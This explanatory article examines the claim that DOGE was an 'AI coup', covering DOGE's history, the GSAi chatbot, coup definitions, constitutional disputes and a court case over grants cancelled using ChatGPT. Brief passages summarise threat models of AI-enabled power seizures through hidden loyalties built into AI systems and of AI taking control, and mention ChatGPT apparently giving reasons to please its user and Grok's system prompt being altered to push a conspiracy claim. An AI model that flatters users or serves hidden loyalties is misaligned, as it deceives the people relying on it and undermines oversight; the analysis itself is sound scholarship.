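# The claim that DOGE was an "AI coup"

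## DOGE, its AI plans and its critics

The Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, is a US executive-branch body that President Donald Trump created on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Elon Musk publicly led it until May of that year. Its staff cut federal jobs, contracts and grants, gained access to computer systems at multiple agencies, and promoted artificial intelligence as a way for a smaller government to keep working. In *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (2025), the researcher and media artist Eryk Salvaggio argued that this was a coup that used promises about AI as an excuse to move political decisions from elected representatives and civil servants to automated systems controlled by a few people. Other critics of the technology industry made related arguments, while DOGE's defenders saw it as an overdue attack on waste.

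### Who does the work and who controls the money

The civil service is the permanent, unelected staff of government agencies, who process pension claims, inspect food, review grant applications and maintain databases. More than two million civilians work for the US federal government, and most of them keep their jobs when the presidency changes hands. Agencies hire them on merit rather than party loyalty, and a career employee who loses a job can often appeal to an independent panel, the Merit Systems Protection Board. A few thousand political appointees sit above them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. Its review of DOGE's personnel, GAO's *DOGE* (2026), contrasts career employees with the political appointees known as Schedule C, whom agency heads can dismiss at any time and who cannot appeal to the board.

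A new president sets the direction through appointees, while career staff apply the law as Congress wrote it, know how the programs run, and can object to an unlawful instruction with some protection against being fired. People who want a stronger presidency think these protections let unelected officials frustrate a president whom the whole country elected.

The Constitution also gives Congress control over spending. The Treasury can pay out funds only under an appropriation that Congress has passed into law. The president proposes a budget and can veto a spending bill, but once a bill is law, the agencies have to spend the money on the purposes Congress named. If the president both commanded the agencies and decided what they could spend, he would have little need of Congress. After Richard Nixon refused to spend large sums that Congress had approved, Congress tightened the rule by passing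 the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. Under the Act, a president who wants to cancel funds must ask Congress, and must release them if Congress does not agree within 45 days of session.

The US Digital Service, the small office that became DOGE, was also subject to this rule. The non-partisan Congressional Research Service's *Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) Executive Order* (2025) reports that the office ran on annual appropriations, and that Congress did not grant the Biden administration's request for authority to let other agencies pay it up to $30 million for its services.

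### From the Digital Service to DOGE

The Obama administration set up the Digital Service in 2014 to improve the government's online services after the botched launch of the health insurance website Healthcare.gov. By 2024 it employed about 220 people on terms of one to four years. In November of that year Trump, then president-elect, announced that Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy would lead a DOGE that offered advice "from outside of Government". Ramaswamy left almost at once, and DOGE was established in January as part of the government.

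Trump set up DOGE by an executive order, which the Federal Register published as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025). He renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it a free-standing unit of the Executive Office of the President. He also created the US DOGE Service Temporary Organization within it, to carry out an 18-month agenda and end on 4 July 2026. The order told each agency head to set up a DOGE team of at least four employees, typically a team lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. DOGE was never legally a department, because only Congress can create one.

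The DOGE Service had the modest stated purpose of "modernizing Federal technology and software", but agency heads had to give it "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, software and IT systems, as far as the law allowed. Trump also set aside any earlier presidential orders that conflicted with this requirement. In February, further orders expanded DOGE's role. They required agencies to prepare large-scale staff reductions and review their regulations, contracts and grants, with DOGE team leads consulted or assisting at many of these steps.

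By the first week of February, the Congressional Research Service had noted press reports that DOGE had sought access to the Treasury's payment systems, which hold information on millions of people and organisations, and that the effort had spread from technology into procurement, property and the substance of agencies' work. Salvaggio listed the Centers for Disease Control, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, and the disability records of the Department of Veterans Affairs. At the Social Security Administration, DOGE staff got into databases with personal information on all Americans, living and dead, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026). Many of the resulting lawsuits rested on the Privacy Act of 1974, according to Larkin's *100 Days of DOGE* (2025). Congress passed that law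 after Watergate to restrict the sharing of personal records, even between federal agencies.

It was hard to establish who was in charge of DOGE. Musk was a senior adviser in the White House, employed as a "special government employee", a category of temporary staff who may work no more than 130 days a year. Administration officials said he had no position in the DOGE Service, yet Trump said in February 2025 that Musk led the overall effort. From 18 February, legal authority over the Service's staff lay with its acting administrator, Amy Gleason. GAO counted 206 DOGE personnel with posts in the Executive Office of the President up to the end of January 2026. That figure is a minimum because the Executive Office did not supply the personnel records that the auditors asked for, ten agencies had not provided the requested information by late July 2026, and the count excluded people who worked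 only in agency DOGE teams. The mismatch between formal titles and actual influence is among the better-documented facts supporting the argument that DOGE had power without accountability.

Musk left in May 2025. In November, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, said of DOGE, "That doesn't exist", and Reuters' *Exclusive-DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter* (2025) presented this as an early disbanding. Kupor soon qualified the remark, writing that DOGE might lack "centralized leadership" but that its principles "remain alive and well". *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026) reports both statements. In December, two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that DOGE was still at work.

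The temporary organization expired on 4 July 2026, and DOGE's website went offline. Mion (2026), in *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*, reported that DOGE had formally shut down, but only the temporary organization had. Under Trump's order, the organization's expiry did not end the order's other provisions, so GAO concluded that the DOGE Service and DOGE staff in the agencies could continue.

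It is unclear whether the permanent arm does much. The public administration scholar Don Moynihan (2026) wrote in *DOGE vs. Civic Tech* in September that it formally exists but seems inactive, and that much of the project list on its website dates from the Biden years. Bogardus and Waldman found more evidence of activity, including a White House request for $35 million, a website still inviting applications, and a remark by Gleason that the Service was "largely continuing that same mission" as the old Digital Service. These accounts can be reconciled, since a small office that repairs government software may well survive under the DOGE name without being anything like the DOGE of early 2025.

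Nearly two dozen people from DOGE also stayed in government, according to the analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer, including the Pentagon's chief data officer. The lawsuits continued past the deadline too. In June 2026 the government asked a federal judge, Ellen Lipton Hollander, to dismiss the Social Security case, arguing that DOGE would soon cease to exist. She refused, comparing the temporary organization to a company that still has to answer for its conduct after it goes out of business.

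### The AI-first strategy

Most of the AI systems in this story are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Developers train such a model on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. It can summarise a contract, sort grants into categories or write computer code, but it can also give a false answer as confidently as a true one. The operator steers the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see and that the operator can change at any time.

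The plans took shape at the General Services Administration, or GSA, the agency that handles purchasing, buildings and shared technology for the rest of the government. In early 2025 Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer, took over its technology arm, Technology Transformation Services, and in the first days of February he called a staff meeting. According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Ally Tells Staff ‘AI-First’ Is the Future of Key Government Agency*, Shedd told the staff that GSA's acting administrator, Stephen Ehikian, was pursuing an "AI-first strategy". His examples included "AI coding agents", programs that would write software for every agency, and he thought that much of the government's work, especially finance tasks, could be automated. Shedd openly tied this to the staff cuts. Salvaggio quotes him as calling a shrinking government with many programs still to run a "huge opportunity for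 technology and automation to come in full force".

The proposal for a central data repository alarmed critics most. Salvaggio quotes Shedd as saying that "the federal government needs a centralized data repository", but in the WIRED report that phrase is the reporters' paraphrase of what their sources had heard. 404 Media later obtained a recording of the meeting. In the passage it published on this subject, Shedd asked for something narrower, "a centralized place to put contracts", so that GSA could analyse them. A database of government contracts is much less frightening than a database of citizens. WIRED's sources may have had a separate, larger idea in mind, but the phrase is weaker evidence for one than Salvaggio's essay makes it appear.

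The same recording does support the worry about personal data, though because of a different plan. Shedd wanted to connect Login.gov, the account the public uses to sign in to government websites, with agencies such as Social Security to verify identities and catch fraud. 404 Media's *Things Are Going to Get Intense* reports that an employee objected that the Privacy Act forbids agencies from sharing personal information without consent, and that staff called the plan "an illegal task". Shedd replied that they should try to get consent, but that "we should still push forward and see what we can do".

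Reporters also described uses of AI outside GSA in those months, on weaker evidence, and Larkin collected their reports. The Washington Post reported that DOGE staff had fed sensitive Department of Education data into AI software to examine the department's spending. Unnamed sources told NBC that a language model would be used to assess the emails in which federal employees had to list five things they did that week, but Musk denied it.

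### GSAi, and where it came from

The most visible product of the AI-first strategy was a chatbot called GSAi. SiliconANGLE (2025), drawing on WIRED, reported in February that GSA had considered Google's Gemini, found it unsuitable and decided to develop its own chatbot, which DOGE planned to use to analyse contract and procurement data. About 150 GSA employees tried it in a pilot that month, and some 1,500 had access by 10 March, according to Fortune (2025). GSA opened it to all its staff later in March.

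John Skiles Skinner wrote in *On GSAi* (2025) that he had worked on the tool from November 2023, more than a year before DOGE existed. Its builders then called it the "AI sandbox" and meant it as a safe place for federal software developers to find out whether AI tools were useful to them. Nobody from the new administration, he wrote, had written "a single line of code for it". Skinner had every reason to resent DOGE, which had fired him, but a GSA spokesperson cited by Larkin likewise said that the agency had developed GSAi in-house over some 18 months, beginning under Biden. DOGE sped up the project and claimed that the tool embodied a strategy.

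The chatbot was also much more limited than the talk around it suggested. FedScoop's *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers* reports, citing a GSA official, that it ran models from Anthropic and Meta, that staff were not meant to use it for official agency decisions, and that the models were not connected to GSA's internal knowledge bases. The agency would measure its success by how many people used it, not by hours or workers saved. Skinner describes a launch event at which Ehikian asked GSAi to write a website and got a page headed "Welcome to Our Company", which did not meet the legal requirements for a federal site. One bad demonstration proves little about what the models could do then or later, but a general-purpose writing assistant with no access to contract files could not have run the government's finances.

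Skinner's reading of the motive is more speculative. He doubts that DOGE wanted to replace the dismissed workers at all, even with machines, as many people feared: "They want our work to end." Yet he later suggests that the firings and the AI were both meant to remove people from evaluating contracts and to automate public spending. He allows that he may be wrong and that it may all have been incompetence. An unnamed official whom the Washington Post quoted in February took the opposite view to Skinner's first one, saying that the goal was "replacing the human workforce with machines".

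The tool outlasted the people who promoted it. GSA launched a government-wide version, USAi, which offered AI models to every federal agency at no charge. In February 2026, GSA replaced Shedd and made him an adviser on fraud prevention, according to its announcement, *Greg Barbaccia Appointed Acting Director of the Technology Transformation Services*.

### The critics

Salvaggio published his essay on 9 February 2025, within a week of Shedd's meeting, while he was a fellow at the online magazine Tech Policy Press. The phrase "AI coup" is his. Larkin, writing in the same magazine in May, quotes him with approval and reports that many observers found DOGE's use of AI "fundamentally anti-democratic". Neither Larkin nor Skinner adopts the phrase "AI coup".

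Several critics better known than Salvaggio made related arguments, whatever term they used. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders warned that replacing civil servants with AI would concentrate power in whoever controls the systems. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York that studies the power of large technology companies, treated DOGE as a case of AI serving those companies' interests at the public's expense. The work of the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi is less directly related. They compare large language models with markets and bureaucracies, as ways of condensing what many people know into a form that others can use. The comparison raises the question of what a government loses when it replaces one with another.

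## What "AI coup" means and whether "coup" is the right word

Salvaggio argues that a government that replaces officials with software loses its politics. He describes a "productivity myth", the belief that a bureaucracy exists only to produce services, information and decisions, and that a government can skip the debate behind them without losing anything. His essay is a short polemic that does not number its steps, but the argument can be reduced to five premises.

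1. Saying "AI can do it" changes the subject. People stop debating whether a public function should go and start debating how a machine would perform it. Hence his opening line, which calls AI "a technology for manufacturing excuses".
2. The AI does not have to work. It only has to look like "a plausible competitor to human decision-making" until the staff are gone, and with them the knowledge that made the institution what it was.
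3. The people who run the system can then redirect the institution. Career officials might object to a new purpose, but a chatbot follows its system prompt.
4. Failure strengthens those people. Salvaggio thinks no current AI is fit to govern, so the systems will break down, and only the people who built them will be able to repair them. Agencies will also pass more work to private contractors.
5. Budget choices thereby leave Congress. Engineers decide how to turn money that Congress appropriated towards the president's goals, and they can refuse to explain the results by citing security, commercial secrecy or the "black box" nature of neural networks. This, he writes, would be the first sign that the coup was complete.

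A reader can accept some of these premises and reject others. Premise 4 is the most vulnerable because it requires the systems to fail. If a model did the work well, nobody would need its makers to rescue the government. Premise 2 hardly depends on how well the systems work, and premise 3 would become more worrying if they worked well, since a reliable system carries out its operator's wishes better than a broken one. The argument could therefore still hold, in a somewhat different form, if AI turned out better than Salvaggio expected. He also writes that the technical elite "must know" their systems are unsuitable, but gives no evidence for this. His argument doesn't depend on that claim, because managers who sincerely believed in the chatbot would also remove the staff.

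The largest leap in the argument is to premise 5. Firing a grants officer and installing a chatbot does not change an appropriations law. Congress loses control of the money only if officials withhold or divert it and nobody makes them stop. Salvaggio partly concedes this near the end, where he says that much of his account assumes "a passive public, a compliant bureaucracy, and a do-nothing Congress". His account also depends on DOGE keeping the courts away by acting in a legal grey area, and on it moving before a public consensus could form against it. Given these conditions, the essay reads better as a warning about what could happen than as a report of something that already had.

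Salvaggio makes a side argument about universities, citing reports that the National Science Foundation was flagging grant applications that contained words such as "bias" and "underrepresented". Researchers who study errors in AI systems also use these words. Cutting their research would leave fewer independent people able to examine the government's new software. The coup he describes could go ahead without these cuts, but they would make it harder to reverse.

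He advises opponents not to let anyone cast them as defenders of waste, because representative politics is not waste. He also advises them not to rest their case on the technical limits of particular systems, because the companies will always promise that the next one will be better. "Do not ask if the machine can be trusted," he writes. "Ask who controls them." This is good advice, but he doesn't follow it when he predicts that failure is "inevitable".

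The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley's Playbook and the AI Coup* soon took up the phrase, recommending Salvaggio's essay to the newsletter's readers and accusing Musk of using AI as "a weapon of mass destruction" against the government. Its account is simpler than Salvaggio's. He describes a small group taking power, but he also traces the coup to a whole society's choices about how far to rely on machines, so the responsibility extends well beyond Musk.

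### Other coups with technology in the name

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, published *The Tech Coup* in September 2024, four months before DOGE existed. In *Resisting the Tech Coup*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), she explained that the title refers to democratic governments losing power to a whole "ecosystem of tech companies", from social media platforms to the makers of spyware and microchips. In her account, governments declined to write rules, and companies ended up making decisions about national security or the use of land and natural resources that no voter had authorised them to make. This kind of coup does not require anyone to fire a civil servant. She proposes clearer legal obligations for companies and a technology office inside each parliament, much like its legal service. Salvaggio's coup starts inside the executive branch with the president's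 backing, so regulating companies would not stop it. The two ideas overlap at premise 4, where contractors take over what the agencies can no longer do.

Some writing about DOGE falls between the two. In *Efficiency − or empire?*, the political scientist Allison Stanger compares Musk's role to that of the British East India Company, which began in 1600 as a trading firm and ended up ruling much of Britain's territory in Asia. She notes that critics were already speaking of a "corporate coup". Her strongest point is that Musk had a conflict of interest, because agencies within DOGE's reach investigated or regulated his companies. Her argument is much weaker when she infers a coordinated plan to put America's money in private hands from the overlap between the names of DOGE and the cryptocurrency Dogecoin.

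People who worry about a takeover by AI itself imagine a very capable system that pursues aims its makers never intended and takes control away from humans altogether. The AI in Salvaggio's essay has no aims. It generates plausible text, which people use to justify what they already wanted to do.

The most similar term is "AI-enabled coup", the title of a report that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025, two months after Salvaggio's essay. They argue that anyone seizing power has always needed other people to cooperate, and that soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to sign. AI that could do their work would remove this check. A small group might then take over a country by making the systems loyal to itself, building hidden loyalties into them, or keeping the most powerful ones for its own use. These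 scenarios require highly capable AI, whereas the coup Salvaggio describes can work with a mediocre chatbot if enough people believe in it for long enough. In both accounts, though, employees who can say no are a safeguard, and the danger grows as they disappear.

### The quarrel over existential risk

Salvaggio thinks warnings about AI takeover help the people he is warning against. He draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote that the atomic bomb has to "be controlled by a centralized, rigidly hierarchical chain of command", and that merely believing a technology is dangerous can spread this rigidity to the rest of society. Salvaggio argues that when Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, compare their products to nuclear weapons, they prepare the public to accept that only a few experts should handle them. In his account, years of lobbying about "existential risk", the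 risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it, have persuaded legislators of both parties that AI is a security threat which only Silicon Valley can control. If an automated agency then leaks data to a foreign power, or a model's invented "fact" sets off a chain of errors in other systems, he argues that the same companies will be the first considered for funding to fix it.

This reflects Salvaggio's doubts about the technology. In the same week that he published the essay, he announced a paper he had co-written, *Stop Treating AGI as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks, is too vague an idea to guide research. Someone who thinks AGI is barely a coherent concept will naturally ask who benefits from fear of it.

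People who take both dangers seriously reply that Salvaggio has set up a false choice. Anyone who used AI to seize power would have to rely on it heavily, and could not easily keep humans in place to check it, because those humans might also resist the seizure. On this view, such a coup would make it easier for an AI system with its own aims to take control later, and keeping many independent people involved in government protects against both dangers. The claim that AI could be dangerous also doesn't imply that Silicon Valley should be in charge of it, and can equally support outside inspection or laws that bind the companies.

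The two dangers are compatible as a matter of logic, and the evidence from DOGE for Salvaggio's theory is thin.

DOGE's promoters talked about efficiency rather than the risk of extinction. Trump's January 2025 order on AI, which Salvaggio quotes, promised to revoke "directives that act as barriers to American AI innovation", which would be odd if the government wanted the public to be afraid. Salvaggio's example of a crisis that benefited American AI companies is the arrival of DeepSeek, a cheap and efficient Chinese model that alarmed politicians because it was foreign competition.

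### What political scientists call a coup

The most widely used definition of a coup is narrow. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared 14 earlier studies and defined coups as "illegal and overt attempts" by the military or other elites within the state "to unseat the sitting executive". An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. DOGE fits this definition better than its defenders might expect. The perpetrators can be civilians, so Musk's lack of an army doesn't rule out a coup, and no one has to die. Attempts must be overt, so acting in public, under published orders, doesn't rule one out either.

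DOGE does not meet Powell and Thyne's criterion for the target of a coup, because nobody tried to remove Trump. They apply this criterion strictly. In December 1964, military leaders in South Vietnam dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders, but they left the president in office, so the event is not in the dataset. Powell and Thyne also exclude 52 cases in which leaders tried to extend their own power, which they classify as *autogolpes*, or self-coups.

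A self-coup is a seizure of unlawful extra power by a leader who already holds office, and scholars disagree about how much it takes. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) uses a strict definition, in which an elected leader is "suspending the constitution outright in order to amass power in one swift sweep", as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Trump did not suspend the Constitution. The Cline Center, a research centre at the University of Illinois that keeps a coup database, uses a broader definition, in which a chief executive commits an "auto-coup" by using illegal or extra-legal means to take on extraordinary powers, "seize the power of other branches of government" or make those branches powerless. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* puts the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021 in this category, among others. A president who unlawfully takes over decisions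 about spending could meet the Cline Center definition without using soldiers.

Liberal Currents' *Is It a Coup?*, which gives a coup scholar's view of DOGE in early 2025, classifies the events as a self-coup in progress whose success was still unknown, because letting them stand would give Trump a veto over all legislation, with no way for Congress to override it. Musk seemed fairly independent, but his power came from Trump, who could have locked him out of every government building the next day. The scholar also suspected that Musk saw computer infrastructure as "the new use of force", but thought Musk was wrong, because what matters in the end is whom the people with guns obey. Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, succeeded in closing parliament in 2021 because soldiers kept the members out.

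Control of a payment system can stop money from reaching an agency, but it cannot settle who is president or protect an engineer whom the president wants gone, which is a problem for Salvaggio's argument. Musk's departure in May 2025 fits the view that his power depended on the president. Salvaggio could answer that the technical elite he describes includes the contractors and engineers who maintain the systems, and that they can outlast any one person. That may be true, but it describes dependence on suppliers, which governments had long before DOGE.

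Bermeo's third category is executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one by one without anyone replacing the executive. Its defining feature is that the changes are made by a vote or by a freely elected official's legal decree, so the leader can present them as the will of the people. Her main example is Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey, who won elections by growing margins while his party passed laws that weakened the courts and the press. Brookings also counts interference with the independence of the civil service as aggrandizement, which brings the concept very close to what DOGE did.

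In *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, Carrier and Carothers (2025) compared Trump's first seven months back in office with democratic backsliding in seven other countries, including Hungary, India and Turkey. They concluded that the administration fits the general pattern but moved unusually fast and put unusual effort into dominating the executive branch itself. They found the damage less severe than in most of the other countries, because Trump had not yet made deep institutional changes like Erdoğan's in Turkey.

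Executive aggrandizement fits best. Trump created DOGE by decree, claimed an electoral mandate for it and left the Constitution formally in force. The fit is imperfect because Bermeo has in mind leaders who work through legal channels, and opponents challenged much of what DOGE did as unlawful. Carrier and Carothers cite a July 2025 count in which plaintiffs had accused the administration of flouting the courts in a third of more than 160 lawsuits with a substantive ruling. Some acts may therefore meet the looser definition of a self-coup. But all these categories describe a president gaining power over the rest of the government, while Salvaggio's main claim is that power was passing to the people who run the machines.

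### The president's authority and Congress's money

DOGE's defenders reject all of these labels, and they have a serious case. Musk made the popular version of it in the Oval Office on 11 February 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported him saying that "The people voted for major government reform" and that giving it to them was democracy. Semafor quoted him calling federal employees an "unelected, fourth, unconstitutional branch of government". On this account, the bureaucrats had already carried out a slow coup. The conservative historian Victor Davis Hanson (2025), in *Sorry, Liberals. DOGE Is 100% Legal. Here’s Why*, added that the president had appointed Musk, so he was not acting on his own.

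The legal foundation is unitary executive theory, the view that the Constitution gives the president full control over everyone in the executive branch. The liberal American Constitution Society's *A Unitary Executive on Steroids Threatens to Crush the Constitution* (2025) summarises supporters' position as making a single person "the ultimate policy maker". If that position is correct, a career official who obstructs a lawful presidential order is defying the voters, and replacing that official, even with a chatbot, takes no power from anyone entitled to it.

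The theory has gained ground since Salvaggio wrote. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not stop a president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the framers had chosen to place executive power "in one person" (quoted in Lucas and O'Neil, *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State*, 2026). But in a second case, which the National Constitution Center describes, the Court did not let Trump fire a Federal Reserve official.

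Michael Poon's *Is DOGE unconstitutional?* (2025) makes the most careful argument for DOGE itself. Poon writes for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that campaigns for limited government, and he does not defend everything DOGE did. He starts from the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which allows officers but not ordinary employees to hold significant power, and generally requires the Senate to confirm officers. Poon argues that no law or order gave Musk the power to make decisions, and that the agencies themselves cancelled the contracts and dismissed the staff. He compares Musk to a White House chief of staff, whom agency heads obey because they expect the president to back him. Poon thinks the real cause of the unease about DOGE is the enormous power that Congress and past presidents have let the executive branch accumulate.

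The government told the courts much the same. Its lawyers said Musk had "no actual or formal authority" to make decisions (Elliott, 2025, *Why Trump Is Downplaying Musk's Role at DOGE in Court*). In a filing reproduced by emptywheel (2025), the defendants went further and said they knew of no legal authority for DOGE to order personnel actions at the agencies in the case. Two days later, Trump told an audience in Miami that he had "put a man named Elon Musk in charge" (Fortune, 2025). Judge Tanya Chutkan, hearing a challenge by a group of states, refused them an emergency order but wrote that they had legitimately questioned what looked like "the unchecked authority of an unelected individual" (Wake Up To Politics, *Elon Musk's Two Battles Contradict Themselves*).

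Critics reply that Congress still controls federal spending, whatever Musk's job title and even if the president controls everyone in the executive branch. Unitary executive theory, in its ordinary form, is about who gives orders to officials, so a person can accept it and still believe those officials must spend what Congress told them to spend. *Slaughter* concerned the removal of commissioners and did not decide this question. Trump and his allies answer that the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 wrongly took a power from the presidency. But Congress's control of spending comes from the Constitution, and the Act only sets out a procedure for protecting it.

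Carrier and Carothers report that by August 2025 GAO had found three violations of the Act. The administration had withheld money for electric vehicle chargers, for the Institute of Museum and Library Services, and for Head Start, a preschool program for poor children. These findings are the best support for the outcome Salvaggio feared in premise 5, since the executive was taking over choices that belonged to Congress. They are much weaker support for the mechanism he proposed, because a budget official can order a payment withheld without using AI.

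Poon's defence holds only if agency officials made the decisions and DOGE merely advised them. If DOGE's staff decided and the agencies signed afterwards, then by the government's own account of what DOGE was allowed to do, people with no legal authority were exercising government power. A federal court later found this lack of authority in the case of the cancelled humanities grants.

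## AI as an excuse: the humanities grants case

Days after Musk left DOGE, Salvaggio returned to his idea of AI as an excuse in *Musk, AI, and the Weaponization of 'Administrative Error'* (2025). He called large language models "pretext generators" and argued that AI helps officials carry out "actions for which nobody wants to be accountable".

An official could use AI as an excuse by having a model write reasons for a decision she had already made, or by blaming the model when the decision turned out badly. The phrase "pretext generators" suggests the first, but Salvaggio's essay is mostly about blame. It describes "an administration of error" that gets the outcomes it wants, attributes the controversial ones to administrative, programming or formatting errors, and shifts the blame "to shoddy tools rather than their own decision to use them".

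His examples don't support this very well, because the people who dodged responsibility in them never claimed that an AI had made the decision. A report from a health commission under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. cited studies that did not exist, which is a common fault of language models, and officials attributed this to "formatting errors". If a model did invent the citations, officials were hiding their use of AI rather than blaming it. The administration also deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia through what it called an "administrative error" and then claimed it had no authority to correct the mistake, but Salvaggio offers no evidence that AI played any part. Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's private company xAI, began answering questions about subjects such as baseball with assertions of a "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed a rogue employee for changing the system prompt.

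A lawsuit over cancelled grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) provides a much better test. The government disclosed DOGE's use of ChatGPT there only after Salvaggio had written his essay.

### How DOGE chose the grants

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 to support scholarship and public education in the humanities. Outside experts and staff assess each application, a council that includes 26 private citizens makes a recommendation, and the agency's chair decides. The NEH almost never canceled a grant after awarding it. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only "a couple" of cancellations, and the examples he gave involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

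In the first days of April 2025, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several individual grantees sued. Federal judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed how the grants were cancelled from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, and ruled in the plaintiffs' favour on 7 May 2026 in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

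The NEH's own staff began the review of its grants, without using AI. On his first day in office, Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and to stop funding "gender ideology". Staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021, when Joe Biden became president, as "high", "medium", "low" or "N/A" for its links to these subjects and to environmental justice. Some of their ratings were as crude as any that came later. For example, they rated a book about Black and indigenous farmers in the Midwest "high" because it discussed racial discrimination and the taking of indigenous people's land.

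DOGE had assigned two men in their twenties to the NEH, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh. Neither had ever worked in government or managed grants. Before they first met the agency's leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "melting pot" and "equality", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". His search terms did not include "white" or "heterosexual". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the acting chair, Michael McDonald, a spreadsheet of 1,295 "Biden Grants" with about $322 million still unspent. He thought the government could "presumably" claw that money back.

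Fox then turned to the 1,162 grants that staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, because the project would celebrate the "historic architecture and culture" of the period. It also answered yes for an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome, because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but the wording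 of the question alone may explain many of the results. A careful human reader would also struggle to say that a humanities project did not relate "at all" to diversity.

Fox's final spreadsheet listed 1,057 grants as DEI, but ChatGPT did not flag all of them. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), that figure combines ChatGPT's yes answers with the grants that staff had already rated as risky. Fox and Cavanaugh also reviewed about 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. They presumed that these were wasteful because they dated from the Biden years, and cancelled most of them too. The plaintiffs did not count ChatGPT's yes answers separately. If the 400 were the grants for which it answered no, it answered yes for about 760 of the 1,162 it assessed, or roughly half the number of grants that DOGE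 cancelled.

On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald, "We're getting pressure from the top on this". Cavanaugh later testified that there was no pressure from the White House and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. McDonald replied the next day that the projects his staff had marked "N/A" were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He asked DOGE to spare any grant whose "DEI Rationale" in the spreadsheet showed no real connection to DEI, but conceded, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice.

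About 40 grants survived, many of them for archives such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. Fox sent the cancellation letters himself from an email account outside the NEH's official system and typed McDonald's signature at the bottom.

### What the court decided

The government maintained that McDonald had made the decisions, and he testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon did not believe this, because McDonald had written the opposite at the time and could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the chair and none to DOGE, and in another case the government's lawyers had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". She therefore held that the cancellations were ultra vires, meaning that the officials had exceeded their legal powers. Michael Poon's defence of DOGE, that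 it only advised while the agencies decided, fails for these grants.

She also found two violations of the Constitution. Under the First Amendment, the government can choose what to say in its own voice, but when it runs a program to support private speech, it may not withdraw money because it dislikes a grantee's viewpoint. The government replied that it has no duty to subsidise every kind of speech, citing a 1991 case in which the Supreme Court let it keep federal family-planning money away from abortion. McMahon pointed out that Congress itself had written that restriction into law. By contrast, Congress had told the NEH to support work reflecting the culture of minority and tribal communities. She found that DOGE separately violated the First Amendment by treating grants as suspect because the Biden administration had awarded them.

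The other violation was of the right to equal protection, which limits the government's power to treat people differently because of characteristics such as race, religion or sex. ChatGPT had answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because the project would recognise their contributions, and no for a program for veterans and others in West Texas to read literature about war. The government asked the judge to apply the most lenient legal test, and said it had been rewarding merit and cutting waste. She answered that race measures neither merit nor waste, and that the cancellations would fail even the lenient test.

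McMahon understood the government to be arguing that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. In the passage she quotes from its brief, the government made the milder claim that Fox had used the tool to "bring out the context" of grants and to "inform DEI rationale". She rejected the argument that ChatGPT was responsible, because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could name a grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. She compared the defence to that of lawyers who file briefs full of invented cases and then blame the chatbot. She held that once officials adopt an AI system's classifications, those classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". A district court's ruling does not bind other courts, but if they follow this one, blaming a model will be of little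 use as a legal defence.

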